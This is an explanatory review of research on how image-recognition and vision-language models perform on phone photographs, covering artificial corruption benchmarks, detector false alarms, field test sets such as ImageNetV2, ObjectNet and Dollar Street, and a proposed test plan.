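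Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of phones in *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation*. Their app reads the coloured bands on rapid medical tests. For each of three types of COVID-19 test, they compared nine phones on test strips that at least two of the phones had photographed, and found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.71, 0.11 and 0.47). It probably helped that the app shows an outline for lining up the strip and crops the picture to the bands, and that the training photographs came from more than 20 phone models. Their analysis tests whether any phones do consistently better or worse than the rest, so it could miss disagreements like those in the example of 100 objects, where neither phone is better.

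Measurement can be more sensitive to the choice of phone than recognition is. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (Olivares, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate the cloudiness of water from Samsung photographs, then tested it on Huawei photographs of the same 103 samples. A printed enclosure kept the light and distance fixed. In fairly clear water, the errors were similar on both phones. In the cloudiest samples, at 20 to 50 turbidity units, the average error was 2.6 units with the Samsung and 19.1 with the Huawei, whose readings were consistently too low. The Samsung used manual exposure and the Huawei automatic, so camera settings may explain part of the gap.

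Fine grading may also be less accurate when the camera changes. In *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades*, models trained on DSLR photographs gave the exact grade for forehead pigmentation in 58.7 percent of DSLR photographs, 55.2 percent of tablet photographs and 50.5 percent of phone photographs.

For vision-language models, the closest evidence comes from small artificial changes. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed after shifts of a few pixels, much less than the difference between two people's framing. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made slight changes of exposure to images from a test of multi-step reasoning:

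| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were almost equally accurate, but Claude's answers changed more than twice as often. These rates of change include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are not directly comparable with the instability that Cidon and colleagues measured.

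### Phone photographs that look artificial to a detector

The same processing can confuse software that tries to tell photographs from AI-generated images. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that modern phones compute pictures from several frames and cameras, often with neural networks related to image generators, so "real" needs a new definition. In their test, one detector accepted all the well-lit iPhone 13 mini photographs as real but only half of those taken in poor light. Another accepted 89 percent of the well-lit photographs and all of those taken in poor light. The test used only a few dozen photographs, too few to establish a general pattern.

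von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, followed this up in September with a collection of 935,399 phone photographs from the web. They ran 12 detectors on a sample of 9,115 (one slow detector processed only 738). A detector gives each image a score and flags it as fake above some threshold. The researchers set each threshold where the rate of missed fakes equals the rate of false alarms, once on images from an older generator and once on a 2026 mixture of real and AI-generated images. The table shows four of the detectors. AUC is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image, so 0.5 is chance.

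| Detector | AUC on the 2026 mixture | False alarms on phone photographs, older threshold | False alarms, 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 97.9% | 58.2% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

With the 2026 thresholds, the 12 detectors flagged between 17 and 91 percent of the real phone photographs. Phone processing may not be the main cause, because a detector that performs at chance would flag about half of real photographs at such a threshold, whichever camera took them, and no detector had an AUC above 0.624. Near-chance performance alone cannot explain Effort's 91 percent, so something in the phone photographs must make Effort rate them as more artificial than the real images in the mixture.

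Von Stryk and Keuper also compared phones with heavy neural processing against older phones without it. Two detectors raised more false alarms on photographs from the newer phones, four raised fewer, and six showed no clear difference. But the phones in the "heavy" group date from 2018 to 2020, and the full collection has only 212 photographs known to come from phones released in 2021 or later.

These false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how well a model recognises an object such as a cup. Many of the detectors rely on faint pixel traces that image generators leave behind, and a phone's noise reduction, sharpening and compression can imitate or erase those traces. Object recognition depends more on shapes and colours that usually survive this processing.

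## Testing with artificially degraded images

A difference in a model's accuracy on photographs from two phones could have several causes. A corruption benchmark narrows them down by degrading a good picture with software and comparing the model's answers on the original and the degraded version.

### The procedure

A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Take a set of images with known labels or answers and measure the model's clean accuracy.
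2. Apply one degradation, such as blur, to every image at several graded strengths.
3. Run the model on each version with the same question, answer format and settings.
4. Subtract the accuracy at each strength from the clean accuracy.

Models tested on images with added random noise should all get the same noisy pixels. *VLM-RobustBench*, a March 2026 test of vision-language models, ensures this by setting the random numbers for each image in advance.

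Since each question appears with both versions of its picture, the tester can also count the answers that changed:

Accuracy drop = share that went from right to wrong − share that went from wrong to right

On one of the two question sets in VLM-RobustBench, the strongest degradations turned 6.3 percent of answers from right to wrong and 1.8 percent from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by about 4.5 points, although about 8 percent of answers switched between right and wrong.

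### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The model for most later tests is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made from ImageNet's validation pictures. They applied 15 corruptions at five strengths each, which gives 75 degraded versions of every picture:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
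- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation and JPEG compression

Some corruptions hide the subject more than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

Corruption error: CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

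E(s, c) is the error rate under corruption c at strength s, and both sums run over the five strengths. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 57 percent for brightness and 89 percent for frosted glass. Its mCE is 76.7 percent, so it makes roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet.

A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any picture. The relative mCE therefore subtracts the errors that each model makes on clean images:

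Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

| Classifier | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

Corrupting the test images raises ResNet-50's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet had come almost entirely from better overall accuracy. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so a developer who compared them only on clean images would choose the less robust model.

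Corruption robustness is formally defined as an average that weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. The mean corruption error (mCE) gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, so frost counts as much as motion blur. A phone app developer could instead weight each corruption's error by how often that corruption appears in users' photographs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model performs on corruptions it was not trained on. They supply four others, including speckle noise and another type of blur, for use during development.

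### Corruptions that web-trained models have already met

Training sets of hundreds of millions of web pictures already contain many of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such set, LAION-400M, for the names of these corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. A model's high score on ImageNet-C may therefore come from training on similar pictures.

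Some evidence suggests that models handle noise better when their training images contain it. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), CLIP kept 65 percent of its clean-image accuracy under shot noise, while a similar model trained on generated images, which lack such noise, kept 36 percent. Generated images differ from real ones in other ways too, so noise in the training data may not account for the whole gap.

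Li and colleagues invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web to make the unfamiliar pictures in their LAION-C dataset. The distortions replace the picture with a mosaic of other pictures, redraw it as short vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways as in a digital glitch, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small stickers, or lighten and darken alternate squares. FID, a measure of the distance between two image collections, is about 70 between LAION-C and LAION, and about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION.

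The researchers merged 285 ImageNet categories into 16, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. They tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. A random guess is right 6 percent of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five strengths:

| Distortion | EVA-G (best model) | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
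|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitch | 70.8 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Light and dark squares | 97.2 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average | 67.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" column combines the best scores of different people. EVA-G still scores 12 points higher on average. Its lead comes from the last three distortions, and the background may explain part of the lead for shapes and stickers. At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise a boat, for instance, partly from the surroundings that are still visible.

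When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large model on pictures with the same six distortions, its average score rose from 57 to 88 percent, so the low scores do not mean that the distortions destroy the information.

LAION-C is a better test than ImageNet-C of how a model handles unfamiliar distortions. But for a developer whose users take blurred photographs, a model's familiarity with blur is an advantage, however the model acquired it. ImageNet-C's corruptions remain more relevant to everyday photographs because phones don't produce distortions like LAION-C's mosaics.

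### Forty-nine degradations of the same questions

VLM-RobustBench uses degraded images to test 11 open vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It includes 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, most of which require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects and offers ten possible answers. There are 133 degradation settings, since 42 of the 49 degradations come in three strengths and the other seven are either on or off. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly.

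Most settings did little harm. At the lowest strength, 80 percent of the combinations of model and degradation cost at most one point on MMBench. The table shows the average accuracy drop, in points, for some of the degradations in two of the families:

| Degradation | Qwen3-VL: low | Medium | High | InternVL3.5: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
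| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| "Upsample" | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |

Averaged over the nine models, the strongest darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1. An appendix table lists a 4.0-point drop from darkening for the Qwen3-VL models alone, but that figure must be too high, because only about 3 percent of their answers went from right to wrong. VLM-RobustBench concludes that how bad a picture looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

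Glass blur is unusual because it does less harm as its strength rises. Motion blur, by contrast, lowered InternVL3.5's score by only 0.7 points at the lowest strength and by 7.3 at the highest. ImageNet-C's version of glass blur blurs the picture slightly, swaps nearby pixels at random, and blurs it again. VLM-RobustBench lists only the width of the blur as changing between strengths. If the amount of swapping stays the same, a wider blur smooths over more of the swapped pixels, which makes the "high" setting milder. Glass blur is also a poor stand-in for the blur in phone photographs, where neighbouring pixels mix but do not change places.

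Three of the on/off changes lowered MMBench scores surprisingly sharply: mirroring the picture by 6.9 points, flipping it top to bottom by 10.3, and inverting its colours by 10.1. These changes can alter the correct answer, although VLM-RobustBench treats the losses as failures of the models. MMBench includes questions about position and colour. If a question asks which side of the table a cup is on, mirroring the picture reverses the answer, and a model that describes the new picture correctly is marked wrong. Covariate shift requires the correct label to stay the same, a condition that these changes break but blur and noise normally meet.

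Letting a model reason before answering did not protect it from degraded images. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0 percent on clean images, compared with 35.2 percent for the version that answers directly. But its worst drop was 23.1 points, against 9.0 for the direct version, presumably because it relied more on the images. *VLM-RobustBench* has since grown to 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, with the same main findings.

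### What the "upsample" setting measures

On MMBench, the "upsample" setting lowered every model's score more than any other setting did, by 26.3 to 33.9 points at its highest strength. The appendix gives only the scale factors (1.5, 3 and 6) and the word "interpolation", so it is unclear whether the program just enlarges the whole picture or also crops the result back to the original size. Cropping after a sixfold enlargement would keep only 1/36 of the picture's area.

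The results are more consistent with cropping than with enlarging the whole picture. Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, so enlarging the picture beforehand should hardly change what the model receives, yet its score fell by 32.1 points. Low resolution is not a good explanation either, since shrinking the pictures to 15 percent of their original scale lowered the four model families' scores by only 4.9 to 9.7 points.

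VLM-RobustBench attributes the loss of up to 34 points to interpolation artefacts, which it suggests disrupt the patches that the image encoder works on, and recommends training with more resampled images. But if the program does crop the images, the models failed because the answer was no longer in the picture, and training could not fix that. The loss would then reflect bad framing, not low resolution.

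### Correcting for answers that need no image

VLM-RobustBench measures each model's no-image baseline, its score from the text alone, and calls the rest of its clean accuracy the visual gain:

Visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image baseline

Relative corruption error = accuracy drop / visual gain

Qwen3-VL-4B answers 88.4 percent of the MMBench questions correctly with the clean image and 40.2 percent with no image, so its visual gain is 48.2 points. The strongest "upsample" setting lowers its accuracy by 26.3 points to 62.1 percent, which removes about 55 percent of that gain. Its relative robustness, 62.1 / 88.4, is 70 percent, which looks better because it includes questions the model could answer without the image.

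Pathak and colleagues subtracted the score for random guessing from their results on low-resolution images. That would be a weaker correction here, because random guessing among MMMU-Pro's ten options scores about 10 percent, while Qwen3-VL-4B scores 24.4 percent on these questions without the images.

The correction also changes the comparison between the two question sets. At the strongest "upsample" setting, models lost 66 percent of the visual gain on MMBench and 73 percent on MMMU-Pro. Without the correction, models seem far more robust on MMMU-Pro, where accuracy fell by an average of 9 points, compared with 31 on MMBench.

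When the visual gain is small, however, the ratio magnifies chance differences. For Qwen3-VL-4B the gain on MMMU-Pro is only 7.1 points, so a drop of 7.4 points gives a relative corruption error of 104 percent. VLM-RobustBench calls this "truly adversarial", since the model does worse with the degraded image than with no image. But the difference between 7.4 and 7.1 points is fewer than two of the 532 questions. By the same measure, degrading the images improved this model's performance by 6.8 percent on average, which is about half a point, or two or three questions. Testers should report the visual gain next to the ratio and be wary of the ratio when the gain is only a few points.

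### Strengths with the same name

VLM-RobustBench's strongest darkening multiplies brightness by 0.1. If the program applies this to the stored pixel values, as image software usually does, white falls from 255 to about 25. In DarkQA, the low-light test of indoor scenes, a loss of 7.5 stops takes white to 24. But accuracy fell by 1.6 points in VLM-RobustBench and almost to the level of guessing in DarkQA.

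Noise is the most likely reason the results of DarkQA and VLM-RobustBench differ. DarkQA adds the noise that comes with a weak signal, while VLM-RobustBench darkens images without adding noise, so a model can still use the differences between pixels. The two tests also use different questions, pictures and models, and their published results don't show which of these factors is responsible. A claim that a model "tolerates strong darkening" is therefore incomplete without the amount of light lost and noise added.

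The same label can mean different strengths in other benchmarks too. VLM-RobustBench uses many of ImageNet-C's corruptions but sets its own strengths. When a strength is defined in pixels, its effect also depends on the size of the image. A 15-pixel blur covers 3 percent of the width of a 500-pixel-wide web picture but 0.4 percent of the width of a 4,032-pixel-wide phone photograph, and it may disappear when the system shrinks the photograph.

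Even a careful summary measure depends on the range of strengths that the tester picks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far nine common changes moved the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 compute from an image. One of their measures takes the two least similar vectors among all the versions of a picture:

R = (1 − smallest cosine similarity) / 2

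R is 0 if every version gives the same vector. Adding more extreme versions can raise R but never lower it, so two values are comparable only if the testers used the same range of versions. Within one range, the accuracy of classifiers built on these vectors fell roughly in a straight line as R rose, so a developer could use R to estimate which pictures will cause errors without labelling them.

Results would be easier to compare if studies described degradation in stops of light, photons per pixel and blur as a share of image width, rather than as "low", "medium" or "high".

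### Predicting losses on real photographs

The main objection to these tests is that software may not imitate real faults well enough to predict what happens in use. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for models that label every pixel of a street scene. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes pictures with ImageNet-C's corruptions at the middle strength, and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on the two kinds of picture, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none:

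| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues consider the average good enough for the artificial test to be a reliable substitute when comparing models. That seems too generous. Better models tend to do better on any picture, so there would be some correlation even if the corruptions looked nothing like real conditions. Artificial frost also predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. A correlation only shows whether the same models do better on both tests, so even a perfect one would not show that performance drops by the same amount on both.

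ImageNet-C's published code for the brightness corruption only makes pictures brighter, so Agnihotri and colleagues' weak result for night comes from comparing overexposure with darkness. The result shows that ImageNet-C has no proper test of poor light, but it leaves open how well a realistic simulation of darkness, with noise added to the raw sensor signal, would predict performance at night.

The usual reply to the objection is that only an artificial test isolates a cause. Real photographs with different faults usually show different things as well. In the waste-sorting study from Bangladesh, for example, harder objects may explain the gaps between phones. When software darkens a picture by four stops, the object, angle and background stay the same, so any consistent drop in performance must come from the darkening. This reply is sound, but it establishes only what caused the drop in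 the test. In a dim kitchen, low light, noise and motion blur occur together, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their effects in three separate tests. The starting pictures are also mostly sharp and well framed, so the test doesn't measure how well models handle a dim picture with half the subject missing.

An artificial test also doesn't measure how common each fault is. To estimate a model's error rate in use, a developer has to weight the error rate at each strength of the fault by the share of users' photographs with that strength. The artificial test can supply the error rates if the simulated fault resembles the real one, but the shares have to come from photographs that users took.

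## Testing with photographs taken in the field

A field test uses new photographs of real things instead of altered copies of old pictures. Three studies from 2019 found that models performed much worse on new photographs, and later researchers have tried to work out how much of the drop came from the photographs themselves and how much from changes in object, place or labelling.

### Pictures that match their labels less clearly

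Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a second test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure. They took pictures that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same years, asked crowdworkers which ones matched their labels, and kept 10,000. Classifiers lost roughly 11 to 14 points on this set, ImageNetV2:

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Accuracy drop (points) |
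|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance cannot explain these losses, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. The losses also don't seem to come from researchers tuning their classifiers to the old test set over years of reuse, because the newest models would then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracy almost returned to its original level.

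In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found out why the ImageNetV2 pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched ImageNetV2 to ImageNet on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agree that a picture shows its label. They estimated it from about ten workers per picture. The Flickr pool contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did, so a high score there was more often luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet but 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

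About two thirds of the loss therefore comes from pictures that match their labels less clearly. Both sets came from Flickr, so the comparison is weak evidence of how classifiers perform on careless phone photographs. But it does show that a small change in how people select test pictures can lower a classifier's accuracy by several points without any change of camera.

### Unusual positions, rooms and angles

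For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers photograph household objects at home with their phones. An app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, six classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. ResNet-152 got 29 percent right.

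Nobody knows how much of this loss comes from blur or poor light. Workers had to confirm that each photograph was not too blurry, but the dataset has no record of the lighting. Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the three things they varied, which were background, orientation and viewpoint. Accuracy differed between the best and worst cases by 15 points for background, 20 for orientation and 15 for viewpoint.

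Those gaps are too large because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging, which counts chance differences as part of the gap. The average kind of object has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. At 29 percent accuracy, the best of four rooms would beat the worst by about 15 points on average even if the room made no difference, and the best of three viewpoints would beat the worst by about 10. The background gap could therefore be entirely chance, so this analysis doesn't show that background matters, though it may.

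Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, tested a different explanation, that the classifiers were naming something else in the room. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 of the photographs and gave the classifiers only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests of the same classifiers on whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 26.9 to 70.3 percent. Cropping removes other objects and also makes the subject larger in the classifier's input, so the effects of clutter and small size can't be separated in this experiment. Accuracy after cropping was still far below that on ImageNet, presumably partly because of odd orientations and the photographs' technical quality.

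### Unfamiliar objects and loose labels

A team of photographers took the Dollar Street pictures, so the dataset tests how models handle unfamiliar subjects more than how they handle amateur photography. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested five commercial recognition services and one research classifier on its photographs of 117 kinds of household item, from 264 homes in 54 countries. People judged whether any of a system's top five labels was correct. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

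DeVries and colleagues think the main reasons are that the objects look different and appear in different surroundings. All six systems labelled a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal as food. Poorer homes may also be darker, but the study did not measure this.

Some of the errors come from the labels. Dollar Street often names things by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A model that answers "mat" has recognised the object but gets no credit. Researchers add a second mismatch when they match Dollar Street's labels to ImageNet's categories to score models. The matching list in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) pairs "ceiling" with "tile roof" and "medication" with "medicine cabinet". DeVries and colleagues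 avoided this problem by using human judges, although all the judges lived in the United States.

### Predicting field accuracy from clean accuracy

On many new test sets, a model's accuracy is predictable from its clean accuracy. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted this line, in percent:

New accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar relationships for several other kinds of shift, including satellite pictures from later years. The models' accuracies fall closer to a straight line after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. For 219 ImageNet models, the line then accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. In further tests on small images, longer training, more pictures of the same kind and different model sizes moved a model along the same line.

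Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness to separate robustness from a model's general accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the clean accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β gives the shifted accuracy of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80 percent on clean images and 75 on shifted ones, while another scores 90 and 76. With the ImageNetV2 line as β, the predicted shifted accuracies are 68.6 and 79.7 percent. The first model has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and the second −3.7, although the second is more accurate on both sets.

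A user would still be better off with the second model, so effective robustness should not be the only basis for choosing. For example, models trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

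Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial corruptions often did not carry over to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several shifts, but it added just one or two points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and one model trained on 300 million extra pictures gained nothing.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP, released in 2021, has substantially smaller accuracy drops than earlier models and sits well above the line for ImageNet-trained classifiers. Removing training pictures at random lowers a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness, so what the pictures show seems to matter more than how many there are. Part of CLIP's advantage may also come from the choice of baseline. The clean test uses pictures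 like those the ImageNet classifiers were trained on, which raises their scores on that test, while CLIP was trained on pictures from the wider web and gets no such benefit. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found that vision-only models and vision-language models follow two separate lines, so a developer should compare a vision-language model with others of its kind.

The relationship between accuracy on clean and shifted data is least dependable for some of the differences that matter most in phone photographs. Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship for Gaussian noise on small images, or for tissue slides from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from 50 to 95 percent on the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant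 features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse on shifted data.

Researchers still use ImageNetV2. In *IronViT* (2026), the encoders PE-Core and SigLIP2 had the best average accuracy over ImageNet and four shifted sets, including ImageNetV2, without training on ImageNet's labels. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports that several recent encoders reach 86 to 89 percent on ImageNet when researchers train a simple classifier on their features. If the linear trend found in 2019 between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy still held at that level, these encoders would score about 76 to 78 percent on ImageNetV2, and encoders trained on web text may well do better. Training specifically for robustness does not guarantee better results on natural pictures. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that "robust" versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its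 tests.

### Waste photographed in two places

The November 2026 waste-sorting study from Bangladesh measured both artificial degradation and a change of place. Jahan and colleagues photographed 172 household and medical items in and around the northern town of Saidpur and trained classifiers to sort them into 23 classes. They tested two of the models on unseen items after heavy JPEG compression, and again after shrinking the pictures to 96 pixels and enlarging them. They also tested the models on another team's photographs from Dhaka, which cover 11 of the classes. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, in percent:

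| Test photographs | ConvNeXt-T | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Saidpur, 23 classes | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| Same, heavy compression | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| Same, reduced to 96 pixels | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| Saidpur, only the 11 shared classes | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| Dhaka, 11 shared classes | 75.0 | 71.6 |

The fourth row is an average of the scores that Jahan and colleagues give for each class, which makes the comparison with Dhaka fairer. The move to Dhaka lowered the scores by 24 and 27 points, while the artificial changes lowered them by at most 3. Scores fell in Dhaka even though the models had an easier task there, choosing among 11 classes instead of 23.

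The two sets differed in the waste they showed as well as the cameras used. The Dhaka team had collected its items from roadsides and dustbins. Almost all the Saidpur items were photographed indoors, and the researchers had discarded blurred and dark pictures. Accuracy also fell very unevenly across the classes. No model recognised any of the mango peel from Dhaka, and these two models recognised only 17 percent of the malta (sweet orange) peel. A worse camera would probably have lowered accuracy across more of the classes. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the peels looked different in the two datasets, but they did not test this.

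### Designs that separate the causes

The cleanest way to measure how a photograph affects a model's performance is to photograph the same object in different ways. *OOWL500* (2021) argues for doing this in a laboratory, and uses drones to photograph objects from a planned set of angles. Laboratory photographs lack the clutter and haste of real use, so they complement a sample of users' photographs but cannot replace it.

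When photographs already exist, annotators can record what is unusual about each one. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical examples of the same class and noted differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden. An analyst can then check which differences are associated with errors. This gives weaker evidence than photographing the same object twice, because unusual stoves may also tend to stand in dark corners, and either the stove or the lighting could cause the errors.

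*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results for each pair of pictures into five outcomes: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, wrong twice with the same answer, and wrong twice with different answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer to both photographs of a stove probably has trouble with the stove, and a better photograph would not help.

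Rephotographing pictures is slow, so Wei and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which ones to rephotograph first. They applied 18 artificial corruptions to each picture and ranked the pictures by the average probability the model gave to the correct label, lowest first. Under mild conditions, testing the first 20 percent found 67 percent of the failures on photographs of a screen and 45 percent of those on photographs of prints. Ranking by the probability of the correct label on the clean picture found 58 and 36 percent. The method finds failures with less rephotographing, but a developer can't use the failure rate among the top-ranked pictures as an estimate for all pictures.

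### A test plan

A developer can combine these designs in one test:

1. **Sample real uploads at random.** Ask users for consent, and keep first attempts as well as the photographs they finally choose. Paid volunteers need checking. In the ObjectNet project, 23 percent of the submitted pictures were photographs of a screen, not of an object.
2. **Record the conditions.** For each photograph, note the light (in lux, or as an exposure value from the metadata), the sharpness, the width of the subject in pixels and the phone model (to measure instability between phones).
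3. **Photograph some objects well and badly.** Take one good picture of each, then change one thing at a time: dim the lamp, move the phone, step back, cut off part of the label. Add a few pictures with several faults.
4. **Keep objects and photographers separate.** If an object or a photographer appears in the training set, leave all of that object's or photographer's pictures out of the test.
5. **Ask people the same questions.** Give them the same files, the same answer format and enough time, and report the model's accuracy separately for photographs that people could read.

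Jahan and colleagues' results show why the fourth step matters. When they split their photographs at random, 155 of the 172 items had pictures in both the training and test sets. A small network trained from scratch scored 96.9 percent on that split but 81.4 percent on new items. Three pretrained models all scored 100 percent on the random split, so those scores could not be used to rank them.

People and models have to do the same task for their scores to be comparable. Seven people in the ObjectNet study scored about 95 percent when asked which objects were in a scene. A classifier has the harder task of picking which of those objects the label refers to, so part of the gap between people and models comes from the difference in tasks.

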